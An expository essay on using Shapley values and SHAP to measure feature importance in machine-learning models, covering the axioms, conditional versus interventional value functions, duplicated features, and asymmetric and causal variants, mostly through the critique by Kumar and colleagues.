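# Shapley Values as a Measure of Feature Importance: Their Limits and the Case for Explanation Methods Built for Specific Uses

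## How Shapley values became a measure of feature importance

A Shapley value is one player's share of what a group earns together. It equals the amount the player adds to the group's earnings on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how people can gain by acting jointly. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain models by treating the input features (such as a loan applicant's income or a patient's age) as the players and the model's prediction as the earnings. Each feature's Shapley value then measures how much that feature mattered to the prediction. Methods that give each feature such a score are called feature attribution methods. The best known is SHAP, a family of methods and a free software package. Its defenders often argue that Shapley values are the only numbers that satisfy a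 short list of reasonable-looking axioms. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accepted the mathematics but argued that it does not make the values a good general measure of importance.

### Why people ask which inputs mattered

People who rely on a large model may need to know what drove a prediction, but the model can combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading its parameters. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, pointed to medicine, where practitioners hesitate to use machine-learning models even when the models outperform the alternatives. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, added that explanations can show how to improve a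 model and help people understand the process behind the data. People may also want to check a model for faults. Kumar and colleagues note that an opaque model may conceal illegal bias or rely on a coincidental pattern in its training data.

The opening example in Štrumbelj and Kononenko is a passenger on the Titanic. Passengers in general had a 32% chance of survival, and a simple model gave this one 67%. The explanation divides the difference among her features. Being female raised her chance, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it only slightly.

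That is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction, whereas a global explanation concerns the whole model. The two can differ, since a feature that decides a few cases may hardly matter on average. Analysts often build global scores out of local ones. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), a study of how to detect peer reviews written by AI, averages the absolute values of a feature's SHAP scores over all the reviews. If the signs were kept, pushes towards "human" and "AI-generated" would cancel out.

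### The game, the formula and a loan

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives every subset S of the players a number v(S), its worth. The empty set is worth nothing: v(∅) = 0. Game theorists call v the characteristic function, and people who explain models usually call it the value function. When player i joins a group S, the worth of the group changes by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

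which is i's marginal contribution to S.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 using only their income and debt, and one applicant scores 85. Her expected score is 50 if the bank knows neither feature, which is the baseline. It is 70 if the bank knows only her income and 55 if it knows only her debt. We can turn this into a game by subtracting the baseline from each score, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do, so that the empty set is worth zero. Income alone is then worth 20, debt alone 5, and the pair 35.

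The Shapley value divides the 35 points between income and the other feature by averaging what each adds to the score over the two orders in which the bank could learn them. The resulting shares add up to 35, which is not true of two simpler rules. Crediting each feature with what it adds on its own gives 20 + 5 = 25, ten points too few. Crediting each with what the score would lose without it gives 30 + 15 = 45, ten points too many.

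| Order in which the bank learns the facts | Income adds | Debt adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 70 − 50 = 20 | 85 − 70 = 15 | 35 |
| Debt, then income | 85 − 55 = 30 | 55 − 50 = 5 | 35 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 25 | 10 | 35 |

So income gets 25 and debt gets 10, and together they make 85 − 50.

With n players there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Many of them put the same group S ahead of player i, so it saves work to go through the groups and weight each by the number of orders that produce it. This gives the usual form of the Shapley value:

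φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the sum runs over every group S that excludes i. With two features, both weights are 1/2, as in the table. With three features, a feature's contribution when it comes first gets weight 1/3, each of its two possible contributions when it comes second gets 1/6, and its contribution when it comes last gets 1/3. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, so twenty features make more than a million groups, which is why so much of the later work concerns approximation.

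### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Averaging over orders is one way to split 35 points. The case for preferring it to every other way rests on four axioms, here in the notation above:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the worth of the whole group, φ(1) + … + φ(n) = v(N). Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j).
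- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φ(i) = 0. If the bank also recorded postcodes, and a postcode never moved the expected score, its share would be 0 and the other two would keep their 25 and 10.
- Additivity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each. If φᵥ(i) is i's share in game v, then φᵥ₊w(i) = φᵥ(i) + φw(i). A bank that added up the scores of two models could add up the attributions as well.

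Štrumbelj and Kononenko list all four axioms, which are completeness, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Kumar and colleagues list only the last three, because they define the Shapley value from the start as an allocation of the whole group's worth, so the players' shares must already add up to that worth. Without completeness, a rule that gave every player zero in every game would satisfy the axioms.

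The uniqueness theorem is that the Shapley value is the only allocation of a given game that satisfies the axioms. This follows because any game is a sum of pieces, one for each group of players, and each piece is worth a fixed amount when the whole group is present and nothing otherwise. The loan game has a piece of 20 for income, a piece of 5 for debt and a piece of 10 that appears only when the bank knows both. The axioms fix every share of a piece: players outside the group get nothing (dummy), members get equal shares (symmetry) and the shares add up to the whole piece (completeness). By additivity, each player's allocation is the sum of its shares, so income gets 20 plus half of 10, and debt gets 5 plus half of 10. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first gave each feature an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, and then proved that the result is the Shapley value.

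The axioms determine the Shapley values uniquely for a given game v, even though additivity compares one game with another. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need not be applied to every possible game. It is enough to apply them to the games formed by adding and subtracting the subgames of v, the smaller games in which only some of the players take part. But v must be specified first. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, point out that a different characteristic function leads to different Shapley values, which are also unique for that function.

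A model does not define v. The bank's model needs both an income and a debt to produce a score, so someone had to decide what "the expected score when the bank knows only her income" means. The missing debt could, for instance, be filled in with debts typical of people with her income or with debts drawn from all applicants. The 70 in the example depends on this choice, which must be made before the theorem applies.

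### From dividing winnings to explaining predictions

In 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, Lloyd Shapley asked what the prospect of having to play a game is worth to a player, so that game theory could handle situations in which one game depends on others. He deduced his value from three axioms. He also adopted some assumptions from the earlier theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: that utility is objective and transferable between players, that the players cooperate, and that the characteristic function adequately describes the game.

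Statisticians applied the formula to regression. A linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, and its R² is the share of the outcome's variance that it explains. When the predictors overlap, there is no obvious way to divide the R² among them, because what each one adds depends on which others are already in the regression. William Kruskal proposed in 1987 to average each predictor's contribution over the orderings in which the predictors can be added. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, treated the problem as a cooperative game in which the predictors are the players and the worth of a set of predictors is the R² of the regression built on it. They wanted to address multicollinearity, meaning correlation among the predictors, which can leave a useful predictor with a negative share of the explained variance. Other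 statisticians had reached the same division independently, some without realising that it was Shapley's. All of this work concerned global importance, since R² measures the fit of a whole regression.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended the use of Shapley values to single predictions. Earlier all-purpose methods had masked one feature at a time to see whether the prediction changed, and they used a small example to show that this can make important features look irrelevant. The logical expression "1 OR 1" is true if at least one of its two parts is true. Masking either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so each value looks irrelevant, although together they determine the result. Considering all subsets of the values fixes this. With both values masked, the chance that the answer is 1 is 3/4, since three of the four possible combinations are true. With either value known, the chance is 1. The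 difference of 1/4 is split equally, so each value gets 1/8.

In earlier work, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had measured the worth of a subset of features by retraining the model on those features alone. In 2010 they kept the trained model and averaged its predictions over the possible values of the features outside the subset, treating every value as equally likely. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, so they used a sample of subsets instead of all of them.

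Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee extended this approach in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) and presented it as SHAP the following year. Their starting point was that six existing methods have the same form. Each one explains a prediction as a baseline plus one number for every feature that is present:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula. The others included LIME, which fits a simple linear model in the neighbourhood of one prediction, and DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's output with its output on a reference input.

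Lundberg and Lee then proposed three properties that any such explanation should have. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Building on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young, they showed that only Shapley values have all three properties "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, once somebody has fixed how to represent absent features. Rival methods of this form that did not use Shapley values therefore violated local accuracy, consistency or both. The result was attractive to practitioners who had half a dozen explanation tools and no principled way to choose among them.

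SHAP was also practical to compute. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP works with any model. It gets all the scores from one weighted linear regression and needs fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy. A later algorithm for models built from decision trees computes the scores in polynomial time, without going through every subset of features.

SHAP is now close to a default in some fields. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a literature search in which 39 of 56 scientific papers that used an explanation method used SHAP, although "SHAP" was itself a search term, which must have raised its share. In reviews of medical research, that share varies widely. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* counts SHAP in 21 of the 22 studies that applied an explanation method, and *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*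 counts it in 27 of the 47 black-box models with a reported explanation method. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, only 9 of 61 studies used SHAP, while 45 used feature-importance rankings. A 2025 snapshot of ClickHouse's *shap* page, which tracks downloads of the Python package, shows 7.5 million downloads in a month and 301 million in total. Automated installations inflate these counts, so they are a poor guide to how many people read the scores.

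### The objection of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar and colleagues identify two justifications for using Shapley values to measure feature importance, and their paper challenges both. One is the values' mathematical properties, and the other is their suitability for the purposes people want explanations to serve.

The mathematical part of the argument is that treating features as players in a game gives explanations properties that people may not expect or want. Some of these problems come from the choice of value function and others from the axioms themselves. The available remedies require more modelling and, in some cases, causal assumptions.

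For the human side of their critique, Kumar and colleagues use a list of motives from the legal and technology scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. People may want an explanation because they feel that anyone subject to a decision is owed one, because they hope to learn how to get a different result, or because they want to debate whether the model's rules are justifiable. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are not naturally suited to any of these purposes. They prefer methods designed for a specific use case, a specific kind of model, and the people who will read the explanation.

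The thesis is about general use. Kumar and colleagues caution against Shapley-based explanations "except in narrowly constrained settings where they admit a clear interpretation". They don't list such settings, but their algebra suggests that a linear model with statistically independent features is a good candidate. In such a model, the marginal contribution of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average, regardless of which features came before it. Suppose that every extra thousand dollars of income adds 2 points to a loan score, and that an applicant earns ten thousand more than the average. Income adds 20 points in every order, so its Shapley value is also 20. In the earlier loan example, income adds 20 points in one order and 30 in the other, so its Shapley value of 25 matches neither contribution.

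## How absent and duplicated features change the scores

In the loan example, the expected score of 70 depended on how the bank filled in the applicant's missing debt. Every method that applies Shapley values to a model has to fill such gaps, and the two usual ways can give very different scores for the same prediction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, the value function is often the analyst's most consequential choice.

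### Two ways to fill the gap

Let x be the input that needs explaining, S the set of features that count as known, and T the remaining features. The known features keep their actual values, xₛ, while the others take random values, Xₜ. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xₜ) | Xₛ = xₛ] − E[f(X)]

where f is the model and E stands for an average. The absent features take values that usually accompany the known ones. The interventional value function leaves out the condition:

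v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xₜ)] − E[f(X)]

An interventional method draws the absent features from the whole population, whatever the values of the known ones. It fills in the applicant's debt from all applicants, whereas a conditional method fills it in from people with her income. If income and debt were statistically independent, the two functions would agree, because her income would carry no information about her debt. The second term in both formulas is the baseline.

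Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function, but their main algorithm, Kernel SHAP, uses the other function. It fills in the unknown features with values drawn from the data without regard to the known ones. They justified this as an approximation that works when the features are independent. TreeSHAP, the algorithm for models built from decision trees, has a version for each function. Kumar and colleagues sorted these and other methods by what each one defines and what it computes. They included Quantitative Input Influence, a 2016 method that simulates interventions on the inputs.

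| Method | Function in the definition | Function the algorithm computes |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Conditional | Interventional |
| Conditional TreeSHAP | Conditional | Conditional |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Interventional | Interventional |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Interventional | Interventional |

So an analyst who runs Kernel SHAP but quotes the original definition is describing a different quantity from the one on the chart. The two can differ greatly when features are strongly correlated.

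### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The two functions differ most visibly on a feature that the model does not use but that correlates with one it does. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a moving company whose model gives every man a score of 1 ("hire") and every woman a 0. The model also receives data on whether each applicant lifts well, but does not use it. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women, none of whom lifts well, so the average score is 0.9.

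A man who lifts well gets a score of 1, which is 0.1 above the average, and the explanation has to divide that 0.1 between his sex and his lifting ability. Under the conditional function, learning that he is a man raises his expected score to 1, because the company hires purely by sex. Learning that he lifts well also raises it to 1, because all the good lifters in the pool are men. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole 0.1 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.05 over the two orders. Lifting ability therefore gets as much credit as sex, even though the company ignores it. Under the interventional function, sex gets 0.1 and lifting ability gets 0.

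Merrick and Taly prove that the interventional result holds in general. If changing a feature never changes the model's output, then replacing its real value with a random one has no effect, wherever the random value comes from. All of the feature's marginal contributions are therefore zero, and so is its score.

For features the model uses, the scores depend on the source of the random values. Suppose the company hires only men who lift well, so the model treats sex and lifting symmetrically. For the same applicant, Kernel SHAP, which draws absent features from the data, gives 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting. Quantitative Input Influence, which draws each absent feature separately, gives 0.075 and 0.475. Drawing all values with equal probability, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2010, gives 0.375 to each. Merrick and Taly conclude that people should choose the reference population to match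 the comparison they care about.

The conditional score for lifting does not violate the dummy axiom, though it appears to. The axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why there is no violation. They take a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and two features that are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the conditional function gives 1/4 to each. The dummy axiom applies to the game v, not the model f, and x₂ adds something in this game because anyone who learns x₂ also learns x₁. People who take the axiom to guarantee that unused features get no credit are assuming something the uniqueness theorem does not cover.

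Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in real data when they trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven received non-zero conditional scores. They concluded that the uniqueness theorem is no reason to prefer one way of setting up the game over another. Their proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces absent features with values from a single input. It is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model itself, but someone still has to choose that input.

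Janzing and colleagues go further, arguing that the interventional function is the correct one. They use Judea Pearl's causal notation, in which do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside, as opposed to observing that X is x. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into a program. A clerk who types a different income into a form changes only that input, even if income and debt are closely linked in real life. The expected output after such an intervention is E[f(xₛ, Xₜ)], the average in the interventional value function. The only causal knowledge required is that the inputs cause the output. On this view, Kernel SHAP's shortcut was right even though the theory behind it was wrong, and researchers who try to estimate the conditional average more accurately are making SHAP worse.

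To support the argument, Janzing and colleagues ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor records. They treated a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average as the correct score, and the interventional scores were much closer to it than the conditional scores were. But for a linear model this product is the interventional Shapley value, so the experiments only show how far conditional scores fall from a standard that defenders of those scores would reject.

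Those defenders think that a feature can matter through other features, which Kumar and colleagues call indirect influence. They cite a 2018 paper by Philip Adler and colleagues, *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, whose authors include three of the four authors of the critique itself. Adler and colleagues hold that one can estimate a feature's information content by trying to predict it from the remaining features. The classic case is redlining, in which a lender refuses certain neighbourhoods and thereby excludes the ethnic groups who live there. A model that never receives ethnicity can still track it through postcodes. If ethnicity counts as a player, the conditional function can give it a score that reveals this, whereas its interventional score is always zero. (Analysts can also test for discrimination directly, without dividing up a prediction.)

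### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the dispute by assigning each value function a different use. Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, co-wrote the paper, which responds directly to Kumar and colleagues. They argue that having two value functions is not a flaw in the Shapley approach. In their view, interventional scores are "true to the model" and suit people who want to know how a particular program behaves, while conditional scores are "true to the data" and suit those who want to learn about the world.

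A linear model trained on health-survey records of 25,535 people predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The records also included body mass index, but the model did not use it. Body mass index had an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, and including it lowered the relative importance of the other features.

For their first test, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the LendingClub website. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the features to their population averages one after another, and recorded how quickly the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is almost bound to happen with a logistic regression, because the log odds of default are a weighted sum of the features. A feature's interventional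 score is therefore how much the log odds change when the feature moves to its average. The test confirms that the scores describe the model, but it doesn't show that an applicant could make any of those changes.

The design of the second test did less to determine the result in advance. Chen and colleagues used gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because the conditional function spreads credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But switching to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and using interventional scores gave a similar benefit. Preparing the conditional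 scores took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

Later papers largely agree that the two functions suit different purposes. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the interventional function for explaining a model and the conditional one for exploring relationships in data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) favours the interventional function for a loan applicant who wants to see which features directly raise the chance of approval, and combines both functions in one decomposition. This division is sensible, but it greatly weakens the defence of Shapley values. If the right score depends on what the reader wants to know, then no single Shapley value measures importance in general, which is a large part of what Kumar and colleagues argued.

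### What each choice costs

Even the function that suits the purpose has practical problems. An exact conditional calculation needs a separate distribution of the absent features for each set of known features, which means up to 2^d distributions for d features. Nobody has enough data to observe them all, so analysts build a second model of how the features relate, for example by assuming a multivariate normal distribution or by training a neural network to generate plausible values. The scores then depend on this second model as well as on the one they are meant to explain.

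Using the training data directly does not help much. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that each of a patient's exact measurements may be unique in the data, so that fixing any one of them leaves only that patient's record. Whichever feature is fixed first then gets the whole difference from the baseline, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Treating similar values as matches makes the scores less fragile, but they then depend on how similar the values have to be.

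Interventional scores are much easier to compute, but they require the model to process inputs that could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) points out that in census data the method may combine "never married" with "husband". Kumar and colleagues give a more systematic example. Suppose a data set has two independent features, X₁ and X₂, both with mean zero, and an analyst adds a third, X₃ = X₁·X₂. To measure the joint contribution of X₁ and X₂, an interventional method keeps their values and draws X₃ at random. If X₁ is 2 and X₂ is 3, then X₃ has to be 6, but the method may well draw −1. The score then includes the model's arbitrary extrapolation to a case unlike any in the training data.

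We can see the effect by comparing two models for this data. One simply outputs X₃, and the other multiplies X₁ by X₂. They agree on every input that can occur, and both predict 6 for the input (2, 3, 6). Their interventional scores have nothing in common:

| Model | Value function | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs X₃ | Interventional | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Multiplies X₁ by X₂ | Interventional | 3 | 3 | 0 |
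| Either model | Conditional | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Whether this is a fault depends on the user's purpose. An engineer may want to know which columns the program reads, since an error in the X₃ column would ruin the first model's predictions but not the second's. A scientist who wants to know what the model has learned about the data doesn't need that distinction. The developer of a harmful model can also exploit it by designing the model so that its interventional scores look harmless.

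*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that restricts the interventional function to realistic inputs. The interventional function is meant to keep unused features from getting credit through correlation, but this aim conflicts with the restriction. In the example above, 6 is the only realistic value of X₃ once X₁ and X₂ are known. A method that allows only that value must give X₁ and X₂ some credit in the model that outputs X₃, even though that model doesn't use them.

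### What happens when a feature has a copy

With the conditional function, the scores also depend on which features count as players. The function can credit features that the model ignores, so an analyst can add any column in the data set as a player, which changes the scores of the existing players. Kumar and colleagues derive this result for any model with a duplicated feature.

Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both have mean zero. For A = 2 and B = 3 it predicts 6, and the baseline is 0. Knowing only A leaves the expected prediction at 0 because B averages zero, and the same holds for knowing only B. The feature added second therefore gets the whole 6. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so both get an average of 3.

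If we add a column C that is an exact copy of B, the predictions stay the same, but the three features can be ordered in six ways, instead of two ways for A and B alone. The prediction becomes certain as soon as A and either B or C are known, and the feature that completes the pair gets the 6.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
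| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A and B used to be equally important, but A's score is now four times B's. Even together, B and C get only 2, one less than B got alone, because they can stand in for each other and one of them has usually arrived before A does. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if B were a sensitive feature and C an innocuous one that matched it perfectly. Two auditors of the same model could report different numbers for B because only one of them had included C.

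The interventional function handles this example better, but it has a different weakness, which is that B's score can vary between models that always make the same predictions. If the model uses A and B, the scores for A, B and C are 3, 3 and 0. If it uses A and C, they are 3, 0 and 3. If it multiplies A by the average of B and C, they are 3, 1.5 and 1.5.

The choice of players also explains an example that Sundararajan and Najmi use to argue that conditional scores can violate additivity. One of their models outputs y² and another outputs x. For the input x = y = 5, a very rare value of both features, y gets 22.5 in the first model and 0 in the second, but 13.25 in a model that adds the two. The mismatch arises because they treat each simple model as a game with one player. If x and y are players in all three games, y gets 11.25 in the first model, 2 in the second and 13.25 in the combined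 one, as additivity requires. The problem can still arise in practice if an analyst explains each part of a combined model with only the features that part uses as players.

### Restricting the orders

An analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether B or its copy C deserves the credit. Frye and colleagues propose using causal knowledge to decide such cases. They argue that if one feature is known to determine another, an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause and none to the effect. The symmetry axiom forbids this because it gives equal shares to equally informative features, so Frye and colleagues drop it.

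Their method, asymmetric Shapley values, works in three steps. The analyst states which features are causes of which others. The method then discards every order in which an effect comes before its cause. Finally it averages the marginal contributions over the remaining orders, using the conditional value function. In symbols, it replaces the equal weight 1/n! on each order π with a weight w(π) that may be zero:

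φ(i) = Σ w(π) × [v(features up to and including i in π) − v(features before i in π)]

The weights must add up to 1. Completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom still hold. When causes come before their effects, a cause gets credit for all the information it provides, including information about its effects, and the effects get credit only for what they add. The analyst can also put effects first, which is useful for some discrimination audits.

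Asymmetric scores can be computed from very incomplete knowledge of the order of the features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They specified only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small symmetric score but the largest asymmetric score. Sex alone carries information about marital status, occupation and working hours, and the symmetric method had credited that information to those features. With time series, the order is already known. In a model that detects epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings, asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 of 178 time steps, while the symmetric scores stayed spread over the whole second.

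Kumar and colleagues accept that this method helps with duplicates, writing that a fully redundant feature then gets zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the A·B example, that is true if C must come after both A and B, since averaging over the two remaining orders gives A, B and C scores of 3, 3 and 0. But if the analyst states only that B causes C, three orders remain: ABC, BAC and BCA. A completes the pair in two of them and B in one, so with equal weights the scores are 4, 2 and 0, and including the copy still moves credit from B to A.

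Dropping symmetry creates another problem. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. For a prediction of 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst then declares that the first feature causes the second with a strength of zero, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 1/2, even though the data and the model stay the same.

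### Intervening in the world

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ)]

The formula of Heskes and colleagues resembles that of Janzing and colleagues, but the intervention is in a different place. Janzing and colleagues change a number in the program's input and leave the other numbers alone. Heskes and colleagues imagine changing the feature in the world, so that its effects change too. For example, changing the season would also change the weather, but changing the weather would not change the season.

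Calculating a causal Shapley value starts with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. For each set S, the method fixes the features in S at their actual values, ignoring their usual causes. It then follows the arrows to find how this affects the absent features, and averages the model's predictions. The usual Shapley formula turns these averages into scores. All four axioms still hold because only v has changed.

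Each marginal contribution has a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change that occurs when the feature takes its actual value while the absent features keep their previous distribution. The indirect part comes from the shift in that distribution. Interventional scores, as Janzing and colleagues define them, contain only the direct part, so they leave out the effect of a root cause that acts entirely through other features.

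Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with bicycle rentals. Suppose a model predicts 10 extra rentals for each degree above the yearly average temperature and ignores the season. An October day and a December day are both 2 degrees below that average, so the model predicts 20 fewer rentals than average for both. The October day is cold for the season, since October days are normally 2 degrees above the yearly average, while the December day is mild, since December days are normally 6 degrees below it.

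| Method | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Causal | +10 | −30 | −30 | +10 |
| Asymmetric | +20 | −40 | −60 | +40 |

The interventional scores describe the program accurately and explain both days in the same way. The causal scores take account of the season, and the asymmetric scores give it even more weight because they credit the root cause with all of its indirect effect. Heskes and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model on real rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 degrees. They generally prefer the causal scores but allow that the asymmetric approach may be closer to how people assign blame when one event follows another.

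In this example, the ordinary conditional function would have given the same scores as the causal one. The two differ when the feature the model uses causes the one it ignores. For example, a model might predict hotel occupancy from the season and receive the temperature without using it. The conditional function credits temperature because it is evidence of the season, while the causal function gives it no credit because changing the temperature would not change the season.

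The direction of the causal arrow also determines how a copied feature affects the scores. If B causes C and the model reads B, then setting C to 3 does not change B, and the causal scores are 3, 3 and 0. If C causes B, setting C also sets B, and the scores are 4, 1 and 1 again. A duplicate can therefore still change the other features' scores under causal Shapley values, but whether it does depends on a causal claim that people can check.

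### Whether needing causal knowledge is a defect

Heskes and colleagues require the analyst to put the features, or groups of features, into a causal order, but not to supply a complete causal graph. For each group whose internal order is unknown, the analyst must also say whether its members correlate because they influence one another or because they share a hidden cause. Asymmetric Shapley values need only the order. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package for R and Python that offers both methods and leaves these specifications to the user.

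Kumar and colleagues regard the dependence on prior knowledge as a significant limitation, because the scores change with what the analyst knows about the features. Frye and colleagues disagree. They concede that wrong causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and they advise users to have an expert verify it. But they see this risk as a consequence of the method's flexibility, and they think users who add causal knowledge are responsible for getting it right.

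There is a good argument for causal methods, because the other methods also make assumptions about how the features are related. Interventional scores treat each input as something that one could change by itself, and conditional scores let correlated features share credit whichever of them is the cause. More data can't always show which assumption is right. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures that produce exactly the same distribution of features but call for different explanations: one feature may cause the other, the reverse may hold, they may influence each other, or a hidden factor may drive both. Bucur (2025), one of their co-authors, still uses these cases in his slides to explain why Shapley values need causal information. An analyst who has to draw a causal arrow makes an assumption that colleagues can see and dispute, which is more honest than leaving it hidden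 in the software's defaults.

But Frye and colleagues themselves say that analysts very rarely know the full causal model behind a data set, which may have thousands of features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review, recommends interventional and conditional scores over causal ones for this reason. The argument for stating causal assumptions openly also supports causal reasoning more than it supports Shapley values. The axioms hold equally well for every causal graph, so they cannot help anyone choose one. Nor can they help anyone decide whether to abandon averages and base the game on what the known features logically guarantee.

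In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still reports two opposing recommendations. Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional value function for almost all uses, while Kjersti Aas and colleagues favour the conditional one in risk management, where they object to scores that come from unrealistic inputs. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. They compared ordinary conditional Shapley values with a version that includes this context, on both synthetic and real data, and found that some associations disappeared and others reversed. The choice of value function can therefore change whether a feature appears to raise or lower a prediction, as well as the size of its score.

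## What the axioms settle and what they leave open

When features are statistically independent, the conditional and interventional value functions agree, so there is no need to choose between them. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are still limited in that case. The axioms determine how to divide a game's total among the features, but the shares may be a poor guide to how the model behaves. The axioms also don't determine which game to use, and two reasonable games can rank the features behind the same prediction in opposite orders.

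### A sum and a product

In a linear model with independent features, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, the expected output puts every unknown feature at its average. When feature i becomes known, βᵢE[Xᵢ] changes to βᵢxᵢ and everything else stays the same, whatever the order. This gives the score already mentioned for linear models:

φ(i) = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

This matches the intuition that a large coefficient makes a feature important, provided the features are on comparable scales. The score is also exactly how much the prediction would fall if feature i moved to its average while the others stayed fixed, so a reader can safely treat it as the effect of a change. Averaging over orders causes no problem here because the averaged values are all equal.

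Now suppose the model multiplies its features, f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d, and each has a mean of zero. As in the earlier product of A and B, a single unknown feature makes the expected output zero, so the last feature to arrive adds the whole of f(x). Each feature comes last in one out of every d orders, which gives

φ(i) = f(x)/d

With three features whose values are 10, 1 and 0.1, the model predicts 1 and each feature gets a score of one third. But adding 0.1 to the smallest value would double the prediction, while adding 0.1 to the largest would raise it only to 1.01. Kumar and colleagues conclude that, for models like this one, the scores give no information about which input changes would affect the output most. The equal split does reflect one sense in which the features matter equally, since setting any one of them to its average would reduce the prediction to zero.

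### What additivity contributes

The equal split of the product follows without the additivity axiom, although Kumar and colleagues present the product as a problem with that axiom. The features are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and completeness makes the shares add up to f(x). The value function had already removed the difference between 10 and 0.1 by replacing the unknown features with their averages.

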